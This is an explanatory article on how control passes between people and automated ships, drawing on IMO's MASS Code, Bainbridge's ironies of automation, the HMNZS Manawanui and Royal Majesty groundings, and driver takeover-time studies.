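# Handover of control between people and automated ships: why it fails and what the law requires

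## What it means to hand over control of a ship

An automated ship is one on which software does part of the crew's work, such as keeping a lookout, following a route or avoiding other vessels. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has a non-mandatory safety code for such ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). It defines a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS, as a ship that can to some degree operate independently of human interaction. Somebody on board or ashore still has to take control when parts fail or the ship meets conditions that its designers did not provide for. A handover is any transfer of control, whether from person to machine, from machine to person, or from one person or place to another. A takeover is a handover in which a person takes control from an automated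 system.

Suppose a cargo ship is crossing open water at two in the morning with nobody on the bridge. Another vessel approaches from the port side. The collision rules require that vessel to give way, but it holds its course. A turn to starboard would normally clear it, but a group of fishing boats lies to starboard. The software can't find a manoeuvre that keeps a safe distance from everyone, so it triggers an alarm in a control room on shore. The operator there looks after six ships and has spent the last forty minutes on a different one. She has to work out which ship the alarm concerns, where it is, what the traffic around it is doing and what the software will do if she does nothing. Then she has to choose what to do, while the other vessel keeps getting closer.

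The scene is hypothetical but plausible. In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe (2023) considers how to design a workplace for an operator who is called by an alarm after a long idle spell. The figure of six ships comes from MUNIN, a European research project on uncrewed ships that ran from 2013 to 2015, whose researchers expected one operator to monitor that many on the open ocean. Porathe's firmest rule is that automation should never quit and hand the ship to an unprepared operator. Much of the difficulty of a handover lies in preparing the operator.

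### Handovers and kinds of control

Control of an automated ship can pass between people and systems in several ways. The crew may switch on the automation to steer after clearing the harbour. The automation may reach a limit and return control to the crew. Control may also pass from the ship to a centre on shore, from one shore centre to another, or from one watch (the people on duty for a set number of hours) to the next.

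Seafarers have long practice in relieving one another on watch. The thesis *Situational awareness preparation in maritime navigational watch handover* nevertheless found that navigators differ in how long they prepare and what routines they follow, and that they seem to know little about how long night vision takes to develop. Watch officers also call the captain when a situation is beyond them, and *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* questioned experienced master mariners about such calls. *Modelling the Processes of Taking Over the Watch* (2021) used today's watch handovers as the pattern for takeovers from automation. The pattern fits only partly, because an officer can't ask a machine about the lights to port as he could a colleague, and has only its display. The study therefore treats an advanced interface as essential.

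What the person does before and after a handover also varies. *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (Rødseth and Wennersberg, 2023) cites a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization that distinguishes four modes. In monitoring, the person watches the displays and acts only if something looks wrong. In the next two modes she supervises the automation, uploading a new voyage plan in strategic control or ordering a new heading and speed in tactical control, and leaves the execution to it. In direct control, she operates the rudder and engine herself. Taking over does not have to mean steering manually. Porathe doubts that remote operators who have long since lost the skill of manoeuvring could manage a completely manual mode, and thinks it may be safer for them to set a heading and speed or drag a waypoint across the chart.

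How closely an officer has to watch the automation depends on how far she can trust it in the current conditions, and in particular on whether she will get a warning in time. Rødseth and Wennersberg give the example of an ordinary autopilot. If no obstacle lies ahead for long enough, the officer can leave it alone. When the same autopilot is steering among other ships, she has to judge continuously whether its course is still safe. If it is connected to a radar that raises an alarm early enough, she can turn to other work again.

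Automation can act without giving people any chance to intervene. On 23 March 2019 the cruise ship Viking Sky, with 1,373 people on board, lost all propulsion in a storm off the Norwegian coast after its diesel generators shut down automatically on signals of low lubricating oil. The ship came within about its own length of grounding before the engineers got generators running again. Porathe, working from an interim investigation report and press coverage, infers that the designers probably wanted to protect the engines and gave the crew no override, the means of taking control away from an automatic function. On this reading, the engineers were on board and awake but could not defer the shutdown, even though sheltered water was only half an hour away.

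### Situational awareness and being out of the loop

To take over well, a person has to know what is going on. *Toward a theory of situation awareness in dynamic systems* (Endsley, 1995) gives the standard account of this knowledge and divides it into three levels. At the first level, perception, the operator in the scene above sees the radar echoes, the wind and her own ship's speed. At the second, comprehension, she understands that the vessel to port ought to give way and is not doing so. At the third, projection, she foresees how close the two ships will pass if nothing changes, and that a starboard turn would put her among the fishing boats. A good screen can give her the first level almost at once, but the third takes longer, and she needs it to choose a manoeuvre. The definition of situational awareness in IMO's MASS Code follows the same three steps and adds the condition of the ship's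 own systems to what a person must perceive.

A supervisor is out of the loop when they have lost track of what the automation and its surroundings are doing. In a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Esin Kiris, an expert system (a program that applies coded rules to give advice) automated a navigation task. When the system failed, low situational awareness was associated with slower decisions. They concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people take in less of the situation because they receive decisions instead of making them. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control the operator had kept. This suggests leaving people some real decisions to make, although the automation then saves less labour.

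### Bainbridge's ironies

Twelve years earlier, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) had explained in *Ironies of Automation* why the problem would persist as automation improved. She wrote about industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She argued that designers tend to regard human operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them, but still leave them the tasks that the designers cannot think how to automate. Operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, often with little support. The two most important are monitoring the automation and stepping in when it fails.

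Taking over control requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions. After a long period of only monitoring, the same operator may overshoot and set the process swinging, and then cannot easily tell whether a fault in the plant or his own corrections are causing the swings. Yet a takeover usually comes when something has already gone wrong, so he needs more skill and a lighter load than on an average day. Knowledge also fades, because people readily recall only what they use often. Bainbridge noted a concern that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. Remote operators who come ashore after years on a bridge are in the same position as those former manual operators.

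Someone who has to act immediately after an alarm also lacks a sense of what has been happening. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they formed predictions and partial decisions, which no list of current readings can replace.

People are also poor at monitoring automated systems. Studies of vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, then asked who would notice when the alarm failed. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer makes decisions faster and using more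 factors than a person can, the person cannot check them in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

Automation can make the hard parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" adds that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

Bainbridge drew on other people's studies, and ships differ from chemical plants, but her argument has lasted. Barry Strauch revisited it in 2017 in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*. The most direct reply from ship designers is to stop requiring constant monitoring. Rødseth and Wennersberg want the system to call an operator when needed and leave her free for other things until then, rather than have her continuously monitor one ship on which mostly nothing happens. This deals with the half-hour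 limit, but not with faded skill or the operator's lack of knowledge of recent events, and it relies heavily on the software recognising when it is approaching its limits. Porathe, who has sketched a display for bringing an operator quickly into the loop, concedes that such a display works only if the automation has interpreted the situation correctly, which will not always be possible.

### Takeover time and time budget

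Bainbridge sorted failures by speed. If a process can wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a person can handle it. For faster failures, the operator needs responses drilled until they can be done without thinking, to gain time. A failure that takes only seconds requires a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advised against building the plant.

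Two quantities make the comparison precise. Both start at the takeover request, the system's signal that a person must take control. Takeover time runs from the request to the person's first deliberate control action. The time budget runs from the request to the last moment at which action can still prevent harm. A first action may be hasty or wrong, so a quick one is not enough. The takeover works only if

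takeover time + further time to understand and act ≤ time budget.

If the two ships in the opening scene will collide in twelve minutes and an evasive manoeuvre needs four minutes to take effect, the time budget is eight minutes. An operator who switches off the automatic steering after one minute has a takeover time of only one minute, but the takeover still fails if she needs nine more minutes to understand the traffic and order the right manoeuvre.

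Rødseth and Wennersberg turn the same idea into a design condition. They call the time an operator needs to gain enough situational awareness to control the ship safely the maximum response time, T_MR. The minimum deadline, T_DL, is the shortest time ahead for which the automation can reliably predict that it will not need the operator. The operator may turn to other things only while T_DL > T_MR. The automation must therefore stop short of its limits and alert the operator while it can still handle the situation, a restriction they call constrained autonomy. A crew asleep during an ocean passage, with no backup on shore, might need 20 minutes to respond. The automation would then have to predict 20 minutes ahead, which they think may be feasible on open sea in fair weather with a good long-range radar.

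One estimate, based partly on experiments with car drivers, is that an operator on shore will very likely need less than a minute to take over. Porathe asks whether the operator will need six seconds or six minutes, and expects minutes if the operator has been busy with another vessel. A system that allows one minute is useless to somebody who needs five. Porathe proposes scheduling operators at different levels of readiness during the day, so that the automation can work from the expected response time. He also wants the screen to count down to the moment the ship will act by itself, because communications will fail at times and some requests will go unanswered. For such cases designers define a fallback state, which the ship enters when it cannot stay within its operational envelope, the conditions and limits within which it can operate safely.

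### Who takes over

The master commands a ship and is responsible for its safe operation. On a conventional ship the master is on board. On a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) the master may be in a remote operations centre, a place away from the ship where qualified people, called remote operators, can operate some or all of its functions. A remote operator need not be the master, so a takeover request can reach somebody who is able to steer the ship but does not command it.

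*Updates on the developments of the IMO MASS Code* (Faivre, 2026), a presentation from the classification society Bureau Veritas, lists the possibility that one master in a centre ashore may be responsible for several ships at once, under conditions that IMO's committees had yet to consider. Two ships could then need the master at the same time. Analysts have paid less attention to the centres than to the ships. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) cites a literature review in which only one method of hazard analysis explicitly took account of communication between vessel and centre.

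The flag state is the state where the ship is registered. Its authorities certify the ship and set its crew, so they are the first officials to judge whether a takeover arrangement is good enough.

### Degrees of autonomy and the empty bridge

When IMO reviewed its rules for automated ships, in an exercise that dates from 2018, it sorted the ships into four degrees of autonomy. The industry still uses them, and West P&I's *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, a guide from a ship insurer, sets them out as follows:

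- Degree 1: the ship has automated processes and decision support. Seafarers on board operate and control it. Some functions may at times run unsupervised, with seafarers ready to take control.
- Degree 2: people elsewhere control the ship remotely, and there are seafarers on board.
- Degree 3: people elsewhere control the ship remotely, and there are no seafarers on board.
- Degree 4: the ship is fully autonomous, and its system makes decisions and takes actions independently.

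The scale mixes how much the software does with where the people are. Rødseth and Wennersberg object that location affects how long somebody needs to respond, not what autonomy is. They would drop the grades and ask only whether the automation can do its job without human attention under given conditions. A ship may also move between degrees during a voyage, for example if a crew runs it in harbour and software runs it on the crossing. IMO's MASS Code uses modes of operation, which can differ between functions and between phases of the voyage.

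A Degree 4 ship is fully autonomous, so it would need no handover. Rødseth and Wennersberg accept that such a ship is in one sense a simpler concept than one that has to cooperate with people, but they doubt that anyone will want it. Owners change a ship's task mid-voyage and are unlikely to leave such a valuable asset unsupervised, and it is very hard to prove that software can cope with everything. If an operator is available anyway, it is usually cheaper to leave the difficult situations to them.

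Handover works differently on a ship whose bridge is sometimes empty than on a ship with nobody on board, even when the same software steers both. If there is a crew, an alarm can wake an officer, who goes to the bridge, looks out of the window and sends somebody to the engine room. This may take many minutes, but it does not depend on a radio link. With nobody on board, the person who takes over sees only the sensor data that arrives over the link, and has no one to send. If the link fails, nobody can take over, and the ship has to reach a fallback state without help.

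The legal question is whether a person who can take over from elsewhere satisfies IMO's existing instruments, which, as the preamble to the MASS Code acknowledges, presuppose a minimum crew on board. Rødseth and Wennersberg see a fair degree of agreement among lawyers that future interpretation may allow the master to be ashore. Yet according to MarineLink's *IMO Agrees on Relevance of STCW to Autonomous Shipping*, an IMO working group took the position in 2023 that STCW, the treaty on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, does not apply to masters and operators in a remote operations centre. A remote master could therefore fall outside the treaty that sets the standards for masters. The MASS Code is non-mandatory and cannot amend the treaties, so the argument for remote control has to rest on their existing wording. It also has to rest on facts about takeovers, because a remote person who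 cannot intervene in the time available can hardly stand in for a crew.

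## Two groundings in which the crew misread the automation

People on the bridge can also fail to take over a ship, even with every control within reach. On 5 October 2024 HMNZS Manawanui, a survey and diving support ship of the Royal New Zealand Navy, ran onto a reef off Samoa. Its officers were using the thruster controls to try to turn it away, but the autopilot was still steering. On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Massachusetts after its autopilot had steered by a false position for more than a day. Both are cases of mode confusion, a mistaken belief about which control mode a system is in.

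### HMNZS Manawanui

The Manawanui was mapping uncharted water near Sinalei Reef, on the south side of the island of Upolu, ahead of a Commonwealth summit in Samoa. It had two azimuth thrusters, propellers under the stern that swivel to steer the ship as well as drive it. When the ship was "in hand", the navy's term for manual control, both thrusters followed the controls on the bridge. In autopilot, the port thruster pointed fore and aft while the starboard one moved to hold the heading. Twice between 18:04 and 18:14, the officers took the ship in hand for a turn and then put it back in autopilot.

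The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* uses the voyage data recorder, which stores instrument readings and the sound on the bridge, to reconstruct what followed. It infers the control mode from how the thrusters moved.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:11:13 | The ship turns to a heading of 340°, towards the reef |
| 18:13:08 | The autopilot goes on |
| 18:13:36 | The officer of the watch, who has charge of the ship, and his supervisor discuss drills for machinery breakdowns |
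| 18:14:47 | He orders a turn to starboard; the thrusters do not follow |
| 18:15:20 | An alarm on the electronic chart starts to sound; nobody mentions it |
| 18:15:53 | He sets the thrusters to 90° and raises power to about 75% |
| 18:15:57 | He tells the supervisor that he has no steering to starboard |
| 18:16:43 | He orders the thrusters astern at 80% power |
| 18:17:00 | Power reaches 100%; both thrusters are still driving the ship ahead |
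| 18:17:20 | The captain arrives on the bridge |
| 18:17:59 | The ship hits the reef at about 10.7 knots |
| 18:19:30 | The ship comes almost to a stop |
| 18:27:40 | The autopilot goes off |

The first impact came 3 minutes 12 seconds after the first order that failed, and the ship's speed rose from about 6 knots to more than 10 in that time. The officers had less time than that to act, because a ship needs room to turn or stop. The ship responded to orders for more power but not to orders for a new direction, so "full astern" drove it harder towards the reef. This looked like a thruster failure, and the officers treated it as one. The captain got the same diagnosis from the officer of the watch, who told her that he had full astern on and the ship was not stopping. As the ship struck, she told him to turn instead, which would not have worked in autopilot either.

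The navy had a bridge card, a short checklist, for a thruster control failure, but nobody followed it. Its first step was to switch from autopilot to manual control. If that failed, the next was to take all thrust off the affected thruster. The ship did not have that fault, but the first step would have fixed the real problem, and even the second would have removed the power that was pushing the ship ahead. After the impact, the crew shut down the engines, tried the backup thruster controls and checked the thruster room for damage. Nobody asked about taking the ship out of auto until 18:27:34. The thrusters were responding again by 18:28, and someone on the recording said "it was in auto and I didn't realise".

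The Court of Inquiry heard competing accounts of the cause and decided between them on the balance of probabilities. It found no sign of a power loss or a steering failure, and the prompt return of control is strong evidence for its conclusion. By the time control returned, the ship was stuck. At 18:46 the captain told the crew to prepare to abandon it. All 75 people survived, but the ship caught fire, capsized and sank. It was the first ship New Zealand's navy had lost at sea since the Second World War, according to ABC News' *Crew mistakes caused the sinking of a New Zealand navy ship*.

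The people who should have caught the error were poorly prepared to do so. The navy certifies an officer's knowledge of a particular ship's systems and handling with a "platform endorsement". The captain and the supervisor had none for the Manawanui. The officer of the watch had one, but the Court found that he had not completed the required courses and was not eligible for it. The supervisor had not finished the azimuth thruster courses either, and did not understand the ship well enough to supervise the officer effectively. Nobody had clearly defined the supervisor's role.

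These gaps had organisational causes. The navy had no authoritative, current document setting out the minimum qualifications for the ship's posts, and the ship had not been through a full work-up (the training programme that prepares a crew for operations) since entering service. Engineering breakdown drills were planned for that morning, but witnesses told the Court that the crew did not hold them because the ship was too close to the reef. The Court ruled out fatigue as an operative factor.

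Three naval officers face a court martial, according to Otago Daily Times' *Charges laid over sinking of HMNZS Manawanui*. One is charged with negligently causing a ship to be lost, and the second with negligently permitting it. The third is charged with negligently permitting the loss or, alternatively, negligently failing to perform a duty, and also with a separate count of failing to perform a duty. Causing the loss carries up to two years in prison, and the Defence Force had not set a date or place for the trial when Samoa News' *Naval officers charged over HMNZS Manawanui sinking* appeared. The captain is one of the three and denies the charges, according to Baird Maritime's *Three Royal New Zealand Navy officers to face court martial*. It appears that no verdict had been reached by early December 2026. The Court of Inquiry could not make findings of guilt, so whether anyone was legally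 negligent remains undecided.

### Royal Majesty

The Royal Majesty's officers meant the autopilot to steer, and it did, but it steered by a wrong position. The ship left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot was in navigation mode, in which it follows a programmed track and corrects for wind and current using positions from a GPS receiver. According to *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose from its connector about 52 minutes into the voyage. The receiver recovered briefly, then lost the satellites for good at about 13:12.

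The cruise line had set up the receiver to fall back on dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its heading and its speed, but doesn't account for sideways drift. When it switched, the receiver chirped for one second and showed SOL (invalid satellite solution) and DR (dead reckoning) on a small screen in the chart room behind the main console. It also marked its data as invalid and closed a switch that could have set off a louder alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

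The autopilot came from another manufacturer, STN Atlas, whose designers had not programmed it to check whether the position data was marked invalid. They expected a GPS receiver that had lost its satellite signal to send blank fields. Raytheon, which made the receiver, labelled its output as GPS data whether the positions came from satellites or dead reckoning, because the industry's data standard had no system-mode code for dead reckoning. The NTSB thought that STN Atlas should have programmed the check anyway. The autopilot kept receiving dead-reckoned positions, and the console display did not change.

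The autopilot did have a safeguard against bad positions. It calculated its own dead-reckoned position and sounded a loud alarm if

|position from the receiver − position calculated by the autopilot| > 200 metres.

With a working antenna, this check compares a satellite position with an estimate. Once the receiver was dead reckoning, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, the instrument that measures a ship's speed. They drifted away from the ship's true position together and stayed almost identical. The alarm for leaving the programmed track was also useless, because the false position was on the track.

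The wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest. When it grounded on Rose and Crown Shoal at 22:25 on 10 June, it was about 17 nautical miles (31 kilometres) from where the officers thought it was. An average drift of only about half a knot is enough to produce that error. The NTSB wrote that the crew had missed the error for more than 34 hours, but its clock times give about 33 and a half hours from the first interruption and just over 33 from the final loss of signal. The 34-hour figure fits the time since departure.

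Three officers shared the watches in four-hour turns, so the error passed through eight changes of watch. Every hour they plotted the ship's position on a paper chart using coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart agreed with the display and added no independent check. The ship also had a Loran-C receiver, which fixes positions by radio signals from land stations. It showed the right position at the grounding site. The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. The NTSB was not persuaded, and concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two receivers.

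The last change of watch is the best documented. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The target was probably a different buoy, far to the west. Glare from the low sun kept him from confirming it by eye, but when the master telephoned, he reported that the ship had passed the buoy. He did not tell the master, or the second officer who relieved him at 20:00, that he had not confirmed the sighting, so the second officer took over with the chief officer's guess presented as fact.

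The second officer then had several warnings. He never saw the next buoy, but told the master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights that turned out to be on Nantucket Island, and later blue and white water ahead. The officer acknowledged each report but did nothing. At about 22:20 the ship veered, and he immediately switched to manual steering. The master felt the ship heel, ran up from his office, put the second radar on a longer range and saw that Nantucket was less than 10 miles away. He ordered hard right rudder, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond. Nobody died, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

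### How mode confusion develops

Mode confusion can occur only when a control's effect or a display's meaning depends on the mode. On the Manawanui, moving the thruster controls turned the ship in manual control but not in autopilot. On the Royal Majesty, the coordinates on the screen could be either a satellite fix or an estimate.

A person can be wrong about which mode a system is in because they changed it and forgot, or because they believe they changed it but did not. The Manawanui's officers had been switching modes every few minutes, so they could easily have remembered taking manual control for the previous turn and thought they had done it for this one. That is conjecture, but it fits the recording. On the Royal Majesty, the receiver changed mode without anyone touching it.

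How a crew responds after misreading the automation depends on whether anything surprises them. The Manawanui's officers were surprised at once, because they ordered a turn and the ship went straight on. They were sure of the mode, so they looked for another cause, and a broken thruster would have explained everything they saw. They took each further failed order as more evidence of a breakdown, and the remedy for a weak response, more power, made things worse. Nothing in the Royal Majesty's equipment surprised its officers. Lights and a missing buoy outside contradicted the display, but the officers gave them less weight than its clear picture of the ship sailing along its track. The NTSB described them as "sailing the map display".

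To take over steering from a machine, a crew must know both what is steering the ship and where the ship is. The Manawanui's officers knew where the danger was, but when they tried to take control back from the machine, they wrongly believed they had succeeded. On the Royal Majesty, the crew had given control to a machine and went on trusting it after its input had failed. The second officer switched to manual steering quickly, but he had no idea where the ship was, so the takeover achieved nothing.

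The Royal Majesty case also fits the usual definition only loosely. The officers correctly believed that the autopilot was in navigation mode, but they were wrong about the mode of a receiver that supplied it with data. In an automated ship with dozens of sensors and several layers of software, an operator can know exactly who or what has control and still be wrong about what information the controlling system is using.

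### Training or design

Both groundings could be seen as failures of training, with equipment that did what its makers intended. Much of the evidence supports this view for the Manawanui. Nothing was broken, the checklist existed, and the people responsible had not finished the courses. The Court of Inquiry took broadly this view. It made recommendations on training, risk management, procedures, staffing and survival equipment, but did not recommend changing how the bridge displays or switches the control mode.

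However, an officer who did hold the endorsement and had completed azimuth thruster training came up to the bridge with the captain before the ship struck, and the autopilot stayed on for another ten minutes. He was advising in an emergency and not working the thruster controls, so this is weak evidence about training in general. But it does suggest that it is hard to keep a correct idea of the system when everyone around is discussing a breakdown. The finding that nothing was broken also doesn't settle whether the bridge made it clear enough that the autopilot was steering. The recorder registered a clear gap between the ordered and actual thruster angles. A warning triggered by that gap, stating that the autopilot was on, could have reached the officer at the controls three minutes before the impact.

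That reply fails for the Royal Majesty. Training was certainly thin, since the second officer had learned the system in three weeks on the job, with no simulator and no test, and the cruise line had not bought the course that STN Atlas offered. But all the watch officers testified that they knew what SOL and DR meant and had seen the letters before. They had some reason for not looking at them. On earlier voyages, the loud position alarm had usually sounded as well whenever the GPS signal became unreliable, so the officers had learned to wait for it. The NTSB called this "primary/backup inversion", a term from the researchers Wiener and Curry for when people come to rely on a backup warning and stop checking the indicator it was meant to back up. The officers had picked up this bad habit through experience, and more of the same experience would have reinforced it.

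The NTSB's probable cause included the officers' overreliance on automation, the company's failure to train them, deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's inaction. The NTSB also cited research by Rothblum and colleagues, which found that poor knowledge of equipment contributed to 35% of 100 marine casualties and poor human-factors design to a third. Poor design doesn't excuse everything, since no display would have stopped the second officer from reporting a buoy he had not seen. But a loud alarm an hour out of Bermuda would have alerted the crew to the fault long before he made that report.

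### Displays and procedures that help

The NTSB's proposed equipment changes follow from how the Royal Majesty's warnings failed. It wanted alarms for critical faults to sound until someone silences them, and the status of important equipment to be displayed on the main console or within sight of it. It also wanted bridge systems to compare positions from several independent receivers and alert the crew when the positions differ. Independence is the important part because the ship's existing comparison lacked it and was worthless. The agency also called for failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers identify how each component can fail and trace the consequences. It thought this would probably have exposed the weak points before the equipment went to sea.

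A ship like the Manawanui instead needs to provide feedback when a person gives an order that the current mode blocks. It could warn the crew, or it could switch the autopilot off whenever someone moves the manual controls firmly. The second option would have saved the Manawanui, but an accidental knock could then leave the ship with nobody steering while everyone believes the autopilot is on. A loud alert must therefore accompany the change. SOLAS, the treaty on ship safety, has a rule on changing from automatic to manual steering, but such a rule does little to protect an officer who thinks the change has already happened.

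Procedures can cover some of what displays miss. The Manawanui's bridge card sensibly begins with a step that is right under several diagnoses. If a ship does not respond to its controls, switching to manual takes a second or two and helps whether the cause is a fault or a forgotten autopilot. Bainbridge wanted drilled responses for fast failures of this kind. Calling out each change of mode would also help. The Court had to infer the changes from thruster movements, which suggests that nobody was announcing them.

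After the Royal Majesty grounding, the NTSB recommended older practices: using landmarks, depth soundings and more than one source of position, and telling the master when an expected buoy does not appear. The officers normally set the depth alarm to sound at 3 metres of water under the keel, but on this voyage they had left it at zero, the harbour setting, a small lapse that disabled the check. At 3 metres, the alarm might have alerted the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. A departure checklist would catch the wrong setting. A relieving officer could also ask how his predecessor had confirmed the last position, and from which instrument.

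### If the same people sat ashore

The mistake made by the Manawanui's officers would be easier to make in a remote operations centre. An operator ashore has to know whether the ship is steering itself, and also whether control rests with her centre, another centre or someone on board. If she orders a turn while control is elsewhere, she will see what the officer of the watch saw, which is a ship that keeps going despite the order. She will also have one more plausible explanation, a failed communications link, and may spend her few minutes on that. Any delay in the link makes the cause harder to identify, because an order that has not yet arrived looks the same as one that arrived and had no effect. If she is looking after several ships, she may also be working the controls of the wrong one.

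A remote operator would have less help than these two crews had. The Manawanui's captain reached the bridge 25 seconds after the call, and within five minutes of the first impact people had inspected the thruster room and reported no damage. On the Royal Majesty, the master felt the ship heel through his office floor, and the lookouts saw the lights and the discoloured water. A remote operator gets such evidence only through the ship's sensors.

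However, the Royal Majesty's crew had that evidence and ignored it, so being on board does not guarantee that people will use it. A shore centre could do better if it had its own position source, such as coastal radar, and software that continuously compared that position with the ship's. The centre could also compare every order with the ship's response. If its only source were the ship's GPS receiver, the people ashore would see the same false track as the crew, and their monitoring would be no more of an independent check than the hourly marks on the paper chart.

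## How long drivers take to resume control

Two groundings can show how a takeover fails, but not how long people usually need to take over. Researchers have measured this time far more often on the road than at sea, usually by having drivers take over from an automated car. They mostly study conditional automation, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes, and the driver may read or watch a film but must take over on request.

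In the latest systematic review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on takeover time, time budgets and how well drivers performed. They found no single takeover time that holds for all situations, and concluded that no fixed time budget can suit every driver and every road.

### A typical experiment

*Take over!*, by Gold, Damböck and colleagues, reported a simulator study in 2013 whose design is still common. The researchers put 32 BMW employees, one at a time, in a full car body on a moving platform, facing a projected three-lane motorway. The simulated car drove itself at up to 120 km/h. The drivers were told that the system was flawless and that they could ignore the road unless it issued a takeover request. To keep them distracted, the researchers repeatedly gave them a visually demanding task for 30 seconds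 at a time, with a running score. Half the drivers did the task on a handheld tablet and half on a screen in the centre console.

After about 14 minutes, while the driver was busy with the task, a tone sounded and an icon appeared on the instrument panel. At the same moment, the vehicle in front swerved into the middle lane, revealing an accident ahead. Half of the drivers were 5 seconds from hitting the crashed vehicles, and the other half were 7 seconds away. They could brake to a stop or move into the empty middle lane.

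The team measured the time from the request to the driver's first conscious manoeuvre, defined as a steering movement of 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed 10% of the way. Smaller inputs may be accidental or may only steady the car. Many later studies adopted these thresholds. Drivers given 5 seconds took an average of 2.06 seconds to brake or 2.27 to steer. Those given 7 seconds took 3.10 seconds to brake and 3.65 to steer. For comparison, a separate group drove the same route manually, without any warning.

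### Results across many studies

Early reviews of such experiments were small. One, covering 11 studies, concluded that anything under 7 seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver, and another, covering 17, concluded that 10 seconds was adequate. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) gathered 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45. The lowest average was 0.69 seconds and the highest was 19.79, which came from a test in which the takeover request was a 60-second countdown. These figures show the variation between experimental conditions, and individual drivers within each condition also differed.

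Most of this research dealt with emergencies, but drivers also have to take over when there is no hurry, such as when approaching a planned motorway exit. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied this case with 26 drivers, who either monitored the automation or read a newspaper until the request came. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Drivers who were reading responded more slowly, and their times varied more. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* (Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues) reported a median delay 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than under time pressure, depending on what the driver had been doing.

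### Why the slowest responses matter most

Most takeovers are quick, but a few take much longer. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, had 12 drivers take over from a Tesla's Autopilot about a dozen times each on English motorways. The median takeover time was 3.08 seconds and the slowest was 15.41 seconds. A 7-second time budget would be more than twice the median but less than half the slowest time.

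A takeover can fail because one driver responds too slowly, even if the average driver would respond in time. Suppose a manufacturer sets a time budget that is long enough in 99 takeovers out of 100. If its cars request a million takeovers a year, drivers will run out of time in 10,000 of them. Cutting half a second from the typical response would prevent few of these failures unless the slow responses also became faster.

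Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and standard deviation of takeover time are strongly correlated (r = 0.82). Conditions that slow the average driver usually widen the spread too, so the mean carries information about the tail. But the same researchers point out that accidents may come from extreme cases beyond the 99.999th percentile, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. An experiment with 30 people can't measure something that happens once in 100,000 takeovers. The published means also exclude participants who never reacted, the group most important to a safety engineer.

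Eriksson and colleagues recommend designing for the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of users, as designers do with body measurements. That seems reasonable for an unhurried takeover, when the car can keep driving until the person is ready. But in an emergency, a time budget set at the 95th percentile would be too short for one response in twenty.

### What lengthens takeover time

Zhang and colleagues estimated the effect of each condition by comparing pairs of groups within the same experiment, so most other factors stayed the same. The table gives the average difference in mean takeover time. An asterisk marks results based on only four or five studies.

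| Comparison | Difference in seconds |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 |
| Using a hand-held device | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task* | +1.19 |
| Other traffic instead of none* | +0.49 |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 |
| Request that the driver can anticipate* | −0.54 |
| Takeover request instead of no request | −0.58 |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 |
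| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request* | −1.41 |

Using a hand-held device delays drivers much more than a visual task on a fixed screen does. The driver has to put the device down and move both arms back to the wheel, which can take longer than noticing and understanding the request to take over. Tasks that only involved thinking or listening had no clear effect on the mean takeover time.

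Drivers take longer to resume control in dense traffic because they have to look around before choosing what to do. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues summarise, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Talking on the phone made less difference, raising the averages to 2.76 and 3.66 seconds.

The lack of data on drowsiness is probably the most important gap in this research. Liang and colleagues define drowsiness as a strong inclination to sleep and distinguish it from fatigue, which may come from long, monotonous monitoring. Either can make it harder for a driver to regain situational awareness. Zhang and colleagues could not include drowsiness or the duration of automated driving in their analysis because so many studies had not recorded them. The result for closed eyes is the nearest substitute for data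 on drowsiness, but a volunteer with closed eyes may be wide awake.

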